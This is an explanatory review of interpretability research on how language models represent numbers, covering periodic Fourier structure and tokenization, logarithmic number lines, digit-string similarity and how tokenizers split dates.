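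The model may still have access to a missing piece, because attention can reach the earlier tokens. Recovering the pieces also does not show that the model represents the number's value, because the probes did not test whether it had worked out each piece's place value. Circles in general provide limited evidence about magnitude, which researchers have mostly studied with straight or logarithmic number lines.

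TunedLens, a general-purpose tool, gave a different result. It learns a simple transformation for each layer that uses the hidden states to predict the model's final token probabilities. It sometimes detected ordinary words five tokens later. For pieces of a number, it reached only about 50 per cent accuracy and detected none more than two tokens later. Someone using TunedLens alone would conclude that models keep track of earlier words better than earlier pieces of a number.

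Štefánik and colleagues conclude that TunedLens underestimates the information about numbers because its transformation is not designed for periodic structure. This is the more plausible reading, because when one probe recovers a piece 99 per cent of the time, another tool's failure to find it does not show that it is missing.

### Steering wrong answers

Štefánik and colleagues also used their probes to look for the results of calculations. Among the problems that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong, the probe for at least one layer found the correct answer in 57 per cent of subtractions, 26 per cent of multiplications and 94 per cent of divisions. This suggests that the model sometimes computes the correct result but fails to output it. The figures are generous, however, because a correct answer from any one layer's probe counts as a success.

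To test whether the waves affect the output, the researchers made an artificial state for each possible answer, adjusting it until the probe's output matched that answer. When a model was about to make a mistake, they blended its state with the artificial state for the correct answer. At the best layers and blending strengths, this corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors.

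The corrections are evidence that models use the structure the probe finds, but they are not a practical way to fix arithmetic errors because the researchers had to supply the correct answer. Removing a layer does not require knowing the answer. The researchers removed, one at a time, the three layers that most often turned a correct intermediate result into a wrong one. Accuracy improved in all three cases for division and in one of three for multiplication, where it rose from 90.4 to 92.9 per cent.

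## What causes the periodic structure

Many of the models with circular number representations also have a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so the tokenizer might be what creates the circles. The argument that they are an artefact of tokenization has three premises:

1. The periods come from the tokenizer. A token of up to three digits can stand for 1,000 values, and the usual periods of 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000.
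2. A peak at one of these periods in a Fourier transform means that the model groups numbers by their remainder. A peak at period 10, for example, would mean that it groups them by last digit.
3. Changing only how the tokenizer cuts numbers would remove the structure.

In *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues report experiments that bear on all three. Their results suggest that the periods come from how people write numbers, and that a peak does not show that the model groups numbers by remainder. They changed the tokenizer only in models trained solely on addition, and the change removed the structure in those models.

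### Peaks in embeddings and in raw counts

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL. *Convergent Evolution* found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system it examined. These included transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3, newer attention-free designs such as Mamba, and two older methods for learning word vectors, GloVe and FastText.

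The researchers found the same peaks without any model, by applying the transform to counts of how often each number token occurs in their training text. This is probably because people use round numbers more than others. Suppose numbers ending in 0 are three times as common as numbers with other endings, and numbers ending in 5 are twice as common. The counts then repeat the pattern 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. Apart from the average, the transform of this pattern has strength 3 at periods 5 and 2.5, strength 1 at periods 10, 3.3 and 2, and zero at all others. Any list that depends only on the last digit can have peaks only at these five periods.

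Counts of number tokens partly reflect the tokenizer, which splits 2024 into "202" and "4", so 2024 adds to the counts for both. But round numbers are also common when numerals are counted whole. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, used a search engine in December 2004 to count the pages containing each whole number up to 100,000. They found regular peaks at round numbers. For example, 1000 appeared on 154 million pages, while 777, itself a popular number, appeared on 13.6 million. *Rounding and magnitude* found in two large collections of English that roundness predicts how often people use a number, especially a large one.

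Token frequency can easily affect embeddings. The models that Fu and colleagues trained use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the vector for a common number has to give it a higher score on average. To test whether frequency is enough to produce the peaks, the researchers replaced every number token in the training text with a random one, keeping each token as common as before. The peaks remained even though the numbers no longer had any connection with the surrounding text.

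These comparisons rule out any one architecture as the source of the peaks. They do not fully separate the effect of decimal notation from that of tokenization, because every system compared learned from decimal text and had one vector for each number.

### Peaks and separable classes

Fu and colleagues use *spectral convergence* to mean that different systems develop peaks at the same periods. They use *geometric convergence* when a linear probe can also separate numbers by their remainder. They prove that a system can have the peaks without the separation.

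Let v(n) be the embedding of the number n, for N numbers starting at 0, and let F_ν be the discrete Fourier transform of these embeddings at frequency ν (period 1/ν), divided by √N. For a period T that divides N, the total power at T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on) is

Φ_T = ‖F_(1/T)‖² + ‖F_(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F_((T−1)/T)‖².

Now sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T. Let μ_r be the average embedding in class r and μ the average of all the embeddings. The main step in the proof is the identity

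(1/T) · Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖² = Φ_T / N.

The power therefore depends only on how far apart the class averages are. The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, the class averages coincide and a trained linear probe does no better than chance.
- For any T ≥ 2, any C, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

The paper states that the result for Φ_T = 0 holds for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2, and another has 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six values correctly. Standard training would not find this threshold, because the best fit gives every class the same probability when the averages are equal.

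To prove that strong power can go with useless classes, the researchers write n = mT + r, where r is the remainder and m is the number of complete periods. They then place each number on a line at

v(n) = A·r + B·m.

A sets the distance between class averages and therefore Φ_T. B spreads out the numbers within each class and has no effect on Φ_T. This table shows the numbers 0 to 9 with T = 2 and A = 1. The strengths omit the factor 1/√N.

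| B | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Strength at period 2 | Strength at period 2.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 5 | 0.3 | 10 of 10 correct |
| 1.2 | 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 | 1, 2.2, 3.4, 4.6, 5.8 | 5 | 3.2 | 6 of 10 correct |

Period 2 has the same power in both arrangements and is the strongest of the short periods in each. But when B is 1.2, odd and even numbers alternate along the line. With 1,000 numbers, the best threshold for separating odd from even would be right 50.1 per cent of the time. The transform pools all the numbers, so a small but consistent difference between the odd and even averages produces a large peak, whereas a probe has to classify each number separately.

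The same thing happens in a trained network. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but probes for the last digit performed at chance. The same probes scored 85.4 on the transformer, on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

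The difference lies in how the embeddings vary within each class. Let D be the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction, which measures how well a linear probe can separate the classes. Let s_min and s_max be the within-class variances in the narrowest and widest directions. Then

Φ_T / (N(T − 1) · s_max) ≤ D ≤ Φ_T / (N · s_min).

In the LSTM, s_max is 8,569 times s_min, so for T = 10 the upper limit is about 77,000 times the lower one. The spectrum alone therefore barely constrains D, which was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembles that of the raw counts, which suggests that its embeddings contain little information about numbers except how common they are. Fu and colleagues conclude that peaks are weak evidence of what a model has learned.

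### Removing parts of the training data

If frequency produces only the peaks, something else in the text must produce separable classes. To find it, Fu and colleagues trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They then repeated the training with different kinds of information removed. This barely changed the peaks, but it did change the scores for the last digit.

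| Change to the training data | What the model can still learn from | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens in view | Words and a few other numbers | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | Nearby context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens in view | Words and one other number | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | A short phrase | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | A few neighbouring tokens | 47.4 |
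| One number token in view | Words only | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | One neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with runs from other documents | Sequences of numbers | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random | Frequency only | About 0 |

Words alone gave a score of 45.0 and sequences of numbers alone gave 28.8. Both are far below 85.4, so each supplies something the other lacks.

The tokenizer may contribute to this result, because each piece of a long numeral counts as a number token. The year 1987 is split into 198|7, so a model that has access to only one number token cannot use both pieces. Some of the apparent interaction between numbers may therefore be between pieces of the same number.

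The experiments also do not identify which contexts reveal the last digit. A phrase such as "about 200 people" could help a model pick out round numbers. But a score of 85.4 also requires distinguishing numbers that end in 3 from those that end in 7, and it is less obvious which words would help with that.

Text can produce circles without any splitting, as Karkada and colleagues showed for the months of the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends their mathematics to other kinds of symmetry and derives, for example, the circle of fifths that appears when a model learns vectors for musical chords. Numbers would fit the pattern if numbers ten apart tend to appear in similar contexts.

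Some periodic structure in large models has no obvious source in decimal notation. In the 300-million-parameter models, probes for the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 scored near chance. In Llama 3 8B, the probe scored 99.8 for division by 3 but was still at chance for 7. In DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the probes scored 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9. Since 7 shares no factor with 10 or 1,000, neither the last digit nor a three-digit group explains why DeepSeek's embeddings separate these classes. DeepSeek differs from the smaller models in size, data and training, so the cause is unclear.

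### Architecture and optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a standard optimizer, with a newer one called Muon. They used a transformer and two recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size. The table gives scores for the last digit.

| Architecture | AdamW | Muon |
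|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |

The peaks were nearly identical in all six cases. The optimizer changed only how well the classes separated, and neither optimizer was better for every architecture. AdamW updated the embeddings even in the Muon runs, so Muon could affect them only through its updates to the rest of the network.

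The LSTM stayed at chance with both 4 and 12 layers, so its size does not explain the failure. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the 12-layer version's score to 39. They also cut the ratio of s_max to s_min from 8,569 to 1,048. Two classical methods for learning word vectors scored 27.1 and 29.3 on the same text. Architecture therefore affects how much of the available information reaches the embeddings.

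### Models trained only on addition

The tokenizer has a much larger effect when a model learns from addition alone. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. With either optimizer, the models developed sharp peaks and nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

Scores stayed near chance in every case for models trained on sums up to 999, where every number was a single token. With Muon, the peaks fell at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, the model learned to solve new problems with one random seed but not with another.

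These two tasks also differ in the size of the numbers and in how many different problems exist. A cleaner comparison used six-digit sums for both tokenizers. Three-digit tokens produced the peaks and the separable classes, while tokens of up to six digits produced neither. The tokenizers still differ in vocabulary size. The six-digit vocabulary is about a thousand times larger, and the model sees each token far less often.

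Fu and colleagues explain the result by the way sums wrap around. If two groups add up to 1,245, for example, the answer's token can hold only 245, and the extra thousand becomes a carry. In general, each group of the answer is

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000,

where a_i and b_i are the groups being added, γ_i is a carry of 0 or 1, and "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. A total of 245 and a total of 1,245 require the same token, so the task itself folds numbers with a period of 1,000. When both numbers and their sum fit in one token, nothing wraps around, and a model can solve the task by placing numbers along a line.

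The formula is exact only when the groups of both addends and the answer line up. Llama 3 groups digits from left to right, so the groups may not line up when the numbers have different lengths. The formula describes what the model has to write, but the tokenizer changed the input as well, so these experiments cannot separate the two effects. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* did separate them.

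Wrapping at 1,000 does not by itself explain why periods 2, 5 and 10 stand out. Fu and colleagues argue that it raises Φ_1000, and with it the power at every period that divides 1,000. But with 1,000 embeddings, Φ_1000 is their total variance, which can be large without a peak at any short period.

When Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums in base 15, the models developed separable classes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from splitting the task into smaller independent ones. The remainders after division by 2 and 5 together determine the last decimal digit, and those after division by 3 and 5 determine the last digit in base 15. Base 16 allows no such split because 2 is the only prime factor of 16.

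This explanation fits all three bases, but the base-16 model could have used the wraparound and still shown arbitrary periods. *Context Staircase* (2026) trained a model on sums that wrap around, and the model arranged the numbers in a ring in steps of 19 (1, 20, 39 and so on). A probe for odd and even numbers could miss such a ring. In ordinary addition with single tokens, the same study found numbers arranged by size, with odd and even numbers separating late in training. Single-token addition can therefore produce some periodic structure, though not reliably.

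Other experiments also suggest that training on language produces periodic structure that training on single-token addition does not. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, already trained on text, to add numbers up to 260, and it solved 99.7 per cent of new problems. Removing the short-period waves from the outputs of all its layers cut this to 27.1 per cent, so the model used them. The same network trained from scratch on these sums showed no such periodic structure. It solved 94.4 per cent, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch solved only 54 per cent, but reached 100 per cent when the researchers gave it embeddings from a model trained on text and kept them fixed.

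Wraparound can also produce circles when each digit has its own token. Satariyan and colleagues found that their multiplication model represents the carry as an angle on a ring. Copying the hidden state from one problem into another transferred the carry in up to 84 per cent of cases for one column of the answer.

### Notation, data, tokenizer and optimizer

In language models, the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 arise mainly because decimal notation leads people to prefer round numbers. The tokenizer makes the peaks easy to measure by giving each number its own vector, but the same preference appears in counts of numerals in untokenized web text. Separable classes also require the contexts in which numbers appear and an architecture that can learn from them. The optimizer affects how cleanly the classes separate.

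The claim that tokenization creates the periodic structure holds best for models trained only on addition. In these models, three-digit tokens produced the structure, longer tokens removed it, and the base determined the periods. Without this influence from tokenization, the result depended on the optimizer and the random seed.

It is still unclear how much the tokenizer contributes to separable classes in ordinary language models, because Fu and colleagues used the same tokenizer for all their models trained on text. Web text also contains long numbers and arithmetic, so both routes could operate in the same model. Levy and Geva found the same decimal structure in Mistral, which uses single-digit tokens, as in Llama 3, so the structure does not require three-digit tokens. But single-digit tokens are also decimal, so this comparison does not show whether the structure depends on decimal tokenization.

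Converting every numeral in a training corpus to base 12 would help separate these causes. The number 100 would be written as 84 but appear just as often, so peaks caused by people's preference for round numbers would stay at periods 2, 5 and 10. Structure that comes from the written digits, or from how the tokenizer groups them, should move to periods such as 3, 4, 6 and 12.

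## Number lines, logarithms and digit strings

Circles with periods such as 10 and 100 give 3 and 903 the same position, so a model also needs some representation of magnitude to compare prices or populations. Researchers disagree about whether this representation is a straight number line, a line compressed like a logarithmic scale, or a mixture of size and digit string, in which 199 resembles 999 because both end in 99.

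### Reading magnitude with a linear probe

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) make the best-known case for a straight number line in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They gave 9,000 addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits to Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and trained linear probes to recover each number from the hidden state at its last digit. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer. More flexible probes did no better, so the researchers concluded that the models encode numbers linearly.

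"Linearly" here describes the probe, not the spacing of the numbers. The probes predicted log₂(x) because the raw values covered too wide a range for stable regression, so they found a straight direction along which numbers are spaced logarithmically. The study did not test whether numbers are evenly spaced.

A high correlation is also easy to achieve on these problems. They were split evenly by number of digits, so digit count alone explains about 99 per cent of the variance in log₂(x). These models use one token per digit, so a probe could score almost perfectly by counting tokens. The first layer's probe did roughly this, giving similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 of Llama 2 7B, the predictions followed the true values closely. Even so, the probes did not recover half of the numbers to within 1 per cent at any layer.

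Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral uses this direction by pushing its hidden states towards larger numbers while it answered four-digit sums. Pushing in layers 14 to 19 increased the answer in 73 per cent of cases. Any increase counted as a success, so the direction affects the size of the answer but may not set a particular value.

Another of their interventions suggests that Mistral adds with individual digits. For 5678 + 1234, they replaced the hidden state at the 6 with the state from the same position in 9999 + 1234. A probe at that position can read the value of the digits so far, which is 56 in the first problem and 99 in the second. If Mistral used that value, it should have answered 11212, which is 9978 + 1234. Instead, it answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234.

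The same logarithmic direction can encode numbers written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained one probe on both ordinary decimals, such as 580, and scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². In Mistral 7B, it predicted the logarithm of both kinds with an R² above 0.998. But a probe trained only on ordinary decimals reached 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained and tested on numbers in scientific papers reached 0.51.

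### Measuring the spacing

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing between numbers in six models. They chose numbers close to successive powers of ten, prompted each model to repeat them, and projected the hidden states onto a line. They estimated β, the factor by which the gap grows from one power of ten to the next. On an evenly spaced line, the gaps between 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 90, 900 and 9,000, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line the gaps are equal, so β is 1. A value below 1 means the compression is stronger than logarithmic.

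The results depended on the method used to choose the line. PCA does not use the numbers' values, while partial least squares (PLS) uses them as a target, which favours a line with even spacing.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

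AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that models compress large numbers and that supervised methods such as PLS can hide this. PCA is the better guide to spacing, but the PCA line accounted for only 31 to 60 per cent of the variation in the states. In Llama 3.1 8B, the line barely put the numbers in order, so β means little for that model.

Larger numbers are also longer, so the researchers repeated the test with random strings of letters. Llama 2 ordered the numbers much better than the letter strings, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.45, which suggests that its number line reflects more than length. Pythia ordered both well, at 0.94 and 0.89, and compressed them almost equally, so its apparent number line could largely reflect the length of the text.

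The range of numbers tested also matters. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 500 to 501 is only about 2 per cent longer than the step from 509 to 510, so an experiment confined to such a range cannot distinguish a logarithmic line from an evenly spaced one.

### Numbers that look alike

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, compared size with spelling. They measured spelling by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Their numerical distance is

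d(x, y) = 1 − e^(−|ln x − ln y|),

apart from a tiny correction that allows for zero. For positive numbers this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger.

| Pair | Edit distance | Numerical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 199 and 999 | 1 | 0.80 |

199 differs from 200 in all three digits but from 999 only in the first. Counting differing digits therefore puts 199 closer to 999, although it is numerically closer to 200.

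The researchers asked six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, the logarithmic distance between the numbers alone explained 61 per cent of the variance in the ratings, the edit distance between their digit strings alone explained 21 per cent, and both together explained 73 per cent. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference |x − y| lowered the combined figure to 57 per cent.

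The question "How similar are these numbers?" is ambiguous, so Marjieh and colleagues also marked the numbers as integers or as text, using the programming notation int() and str(). Edit distance alone then explained 16 per cent of the variance for integers and 31 per cent for text. Marking the numbers as integers therefore made the digit strings less influential than marking them as text, but didn't remove their influence.

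The same mixture appeared in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained one probe to predict numerical distance and another to predict edit distance. The numerical probe's output correlated with numerical distance at 0.92, but also with edit distance at 0.39. Some overlap is expected, because numerals of different lengths tend to differ in both size and spelling.

Similar digits can also lead models to make wrong decisions. In one test, a model had to choose between test tubes with chemical concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million when the target was 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar digits, rather than the closer value, in 37 per cent of such problems, compared with 11 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.02 per cent for GPT-4o. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47, 19 and 0.4 per cent.

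Splitting numbers into several tokens did not cause the resemblance in the ratings, at least in most of these models. The researchers chose 0 to 999 because, they say, every number in that range is a single token in all six models. This is true of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3, but doubtful for Mixtral, whose developer used single-digit tokens in Mistral 7B. In the first three models, 199 and 999 have no token in common, so the models must have learned from text that the two numerals share digits.

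When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 4, edit distance became a better predictor than numerical distance in both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. But 936 of the 1,000 numerals have four or five digits in base 4, and these tokenizers split numerals of that length. The stronger effect of edit distance could come from the splitting or from the unfamiliar notation.

### Distances between 26 numbers

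Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared whole hidden states, which avoids choosing a line. Under Weber's law, from the study of human perception, the smallest difference people notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. A logarithmic scale with uniform precision has this property.

The study used 26 values: every number from 1 to 10, then 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1000. Cacioli put each value into five short sentences, averaged its hidden states and calculated the distance between each of the 325 pairs. He then compared these distances with those that different scales predict. On an evenly spaced scale, 100 and 1000 are a hundred times further apart than 1 and 10, while on a logarithmic scale the two distances are equal. He did the same for 19 durations, from one second to a year, and 14 lengths, from one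 metre to 1,000 kilometres.

The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In all 16 upper layers of each model, logarithmic spacing fitted numbers, durations and lengths better than even spacing did. At the layers where the pattern was clearest, the distances between Llama's representations of numbers had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 with the even-spacing prediction. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later and tested only on numbers, but the fit was weaker.

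Digit count contributes to the pattern but cannot produce most of it. It rises with the logarithm, and among these 26 values it accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation in log-magnitude. Cacioli estimated how much of the variance in the distances each explains when the other is held constant. Log-magnitude explained 55 to 63 per cent, and digit count explained 8 to 15 per cent.

The comparison between Llama and Mistral is the most relevant to tokenization. Llama's tokenizer keeps 25 of the 26 values whole, while Mistral's splits all of them, including single digits, because it puts a separate space token first. Both models have logarithmic geometry, so this geometry can occur with or without splitting. Splitting could still affect how closely a model follows the logarithmic pattern, but these models differ in too many other ways to measure that effect. Both models also learned from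 decimal text, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of notation.

Cacioli also reports a control limited to single-token values, in which R² changed by only 0.006. This adds little, because Llama splits only one of the values, 1000. Mistral has no single-token values to test.

The choice of values also limits the study. Sixteen of the 26 are multiples of ten, which share one position on every circle with a period of 2, 5 or 10, so those circles add nothing to the distances between them. Cacioli never looked for periodic structure, having planned to do so only if the other models fitted poorly. Digit count is also a weak stand-in for the digits, since 200 and 700 have the same count but different positions on Levy and Geva's digit circles. Finally, 26 points cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten similarly.

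### Number frequencies as a cause

The proposed explanation is efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience. A system with limited precision does best to spend most of it on the inputs it meets most often. Let s(n) be a number's position on the line. The slope s′(n) is the amount of space the line gives to numbers near n. If a number's frequency is proportional to 1/n and space is proportional to frequency, then

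s(n) = ∫ dn/n = ln n.

A logarithmic line therefore needs no special design, only training text in which small numbers are common and large ones rare.

Real text comes close to this. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1000 and found that their frequency falls roughly as 1/n^0.77. A related pattern appears in Olmo-mix-1124, a collection of pretraining text in which *Benford's Curse* examined the first digits of numbers. They follow Benford's law,

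P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

by which 30 per cent of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent start with 9. Frequencies proportional to 1/n produce exactly these percentages.

The models match the theory less closely than it first appears. With an exponent of 0.77, the same calculation makes s(n) proportional to n^0.23, so the distance from 100 to 1000 would be 2.9 times the distance from 1 to 10. Cacioli's fitted power was about 0.01, which makes the two distances nearly equal, so the models compress numbers more than this simple version of the theory predicts. Cacioli suggests this is because numbers have to share space in a hidden state with everything else it represents. But the fitted power was the same in all three models, so it may just be the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed.

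Token frequency does not shape distances this way for every kind of word. Cacioli chose 26 nouns about as common as the 26 numbers. The distances between these nouns followed meaning and had almost no relation to frequency. If frequency explains the spacing of numbers, it must do so together with their order.

Another possible cause is how often numbers appear together in text. Karkada and colleagues showed that co-occurrence can shape the representation of words such as month names. It would favour logarithmic spacing if 10 and 20 were as strongly associated as 100 and 200. Their experiments covered months, years and places, so they do not establish how ordinary numbers are spaced.

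Both explanations attribute the spacing to the training text, and neither depends on where the tokenizer splits numbers. Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence for efficient coding is correlational. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text in which large numbers are as common as small ones and check whether the spacing becomes more even.

### Geometry and behaviour

A model with logarithmic geometry could still get comparisons between quantities wrong. Cacioli asked Llama and Mistral which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. Llama was right 78.5 per cent of the time and Mistral 74.8 per cent. Llama's accuracy rose from 75 per cent when the quantities differed by 5 per cent to 89 per cent when one was three times the other. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference.

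Dependence on the ratio between two numbers is consistent with a logarithmic number line but does not prove that one exists. *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, a review of human number perception, describes two models that make similar predictions. One has a logarithmic scale with constant noise, and the other has an evenly spaced scale with noise that grows with the number.

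Both models scored between 47 and 50 per cent on durations and lengths, no better than guessing, yet their hidden states had logarithmic geometry for these quantities too. The most likely reason for the low scores is that the test mixed units. In the hidden states, "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were further apart than different durations in the same unit, so comparing them requires a conversion. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not, so the low scores don't show that the models can't compare durations.

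Mistral's results also depended on the prompt. In one test it scored 50 per cent on plain numerals such as 47 and 83, because it chose its answer by position. It compared numerals almost perfectly with the prompts Cacioli used for causal interventions. Yuchi and colleagues likewise found models that often answered comparisons wrongly even though their hidden states contained the correct result.

The interventions changed hidden states along a direction that a probe had linked to log-magnitude. At layer 5 of Llama, this shifted the model's choices about 4.1 times as much as changes along random directions did. At layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. In Mistral, the ratio fell from 2.9 in an early layer to 2.3 in a late one.

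These effects are small, at most 2.8 percentage points, and the direction is uncertain. The probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 values to fit, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. The effect may be weak in late layers because the model has already copied the relevant information elsewhere, leaving behind a clear pattern that no longer affects the answer. When Zhu and colleagues replaced hidden states in Mistral, changes at the number tokens mattered mainly before layer 14, and changes at the prompt's last token mattered mainly after layer 20.

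### Line, logarithm and circles together

AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli both treat Zhu and colleagues' result as a claim about even spacing that their own results qualify. Since those probes predicted logarithms, the findings conflict much less than the papers suggest. Periodic structure can fit in as well. Suppose part of a hidden state consists of a logarithmic coordinate and a circle with period 10:

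h(n) = [3 log₁₀ n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)].

This is an invented example, but it shows how one set of states can support all three descriptions.

| Pair | Distance on the logarithmic coordinate | Distance on the circle | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 0.007 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 199 and 209 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 199 and 999 | 2.102 | 0 | 2.102 |

A linear probe could read log₁₀ n exactly from these states. Comparing distances between widely spaced numbers, as Cacioli did, would mainly reveal the logarithmic coordinate, while a Fourier transform over consecutive numbers would reveal the circle. Among numbers close in value, the states also resemble representations of digit strings, because the state for 199 is nearer to the state for 209, which shares its last digit, than to the state for 200.

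Giving each digit its own circle would extend this effect. The numerals 199 and 999 would share positions on the tens and units circles, so they would lie closer together than their sizes suggest. The string-like similarity that Marjieh and colleagues found may therefore come from digit circles like those in Llama 3, not from a separate record of spelling. Pairs such as 123 and 234 could help test this, because they are only two edits apart (deleting the 1 and adding a 4) but have no digit in the same place.

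A linear probe can succeed even without a separate number line. Karkada and colleagues prove that it can recover a coordinate from waves alone, if they include waves as long as the whole range. For a coordinate x between −1 and 1, the probe can use the sum

x = (2/π) · [sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …].

The longest wave explains 61 per cent of the variance in x, the five longest explain 89 per cent and the ten longest explain 94 per cent. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 repeat too often to do this for numbers up to 1,000. So when a probe recovers magnitude, the model may have a number line, a set of long waves or both.

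*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) provides some evidence that magnitude coexists with other properties. The study covered the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. In the Qwen2.5 model trained further on mathematics, the magnitude direction was at 88.8° to the direction separating odd from even numbers, and at 68.8° to the one separating primes from composites. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps magnitude and parity largely independent.

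The choice of numbers partly explains these angles. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, so the difference between the two groups has almost no component along the magnitude direction if the numbers are evenly spaced. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, which would tilt the direction separating them towards magnitude. The sentences also named the property, as in "The set of odd numbers includes three", so the parity direction may partly reflect the word "odd".

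## Dates and calendar time

A date written in digits without separators, such as 20250312, combines the year, month and day in one numeral. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits it into 202|503|12. The day gets its own token, but "503" joins the last digit of the year to the month, so it appears in every March date of a year ending in 5. One month later the middle token is 504, and one year later it is 603.

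The cuts change with the way people write the date. The table leaves out spaces.

| 12 March 2025 | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 20250312 | 202, 503, 12 | 20, 250, 312 |
| 03122025 | 031, 220, 25 | 03, 122, 025 |
| 2025-03-12 | 202, 5, -, 03, -, 12 | 2, 025, -, 03, -, 12 |
| 12 March 2025 | 12, March, 202, 5 | 12, March, 2, 025 |

Hyphens and month names break up the run of digits, so no token in the last two rows crosses a boundary between year, month and day, although the year is still split into two tokens. Single-digit tokens never cross these boundaries either, but they split 20250312 into eight tokens.

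### The date fragmentation ratio

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measure how far a tokenizer departs from an ideal division with one token each for the year, month and day. Their date fragmentation ratio is

F = 0.10·s + 0.10·d + 0.05·(N − N_b) + 0.30·θ.

Here s is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up the year, month or day, and d is 1 if it loses a separator. Each is 0 otherwise. N is the number of tokens, and N_b is the number in the ideal division. The last term, θ, is one minus the cosine similarity between the token counts of the two divisions, so it is 0 when the divisions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

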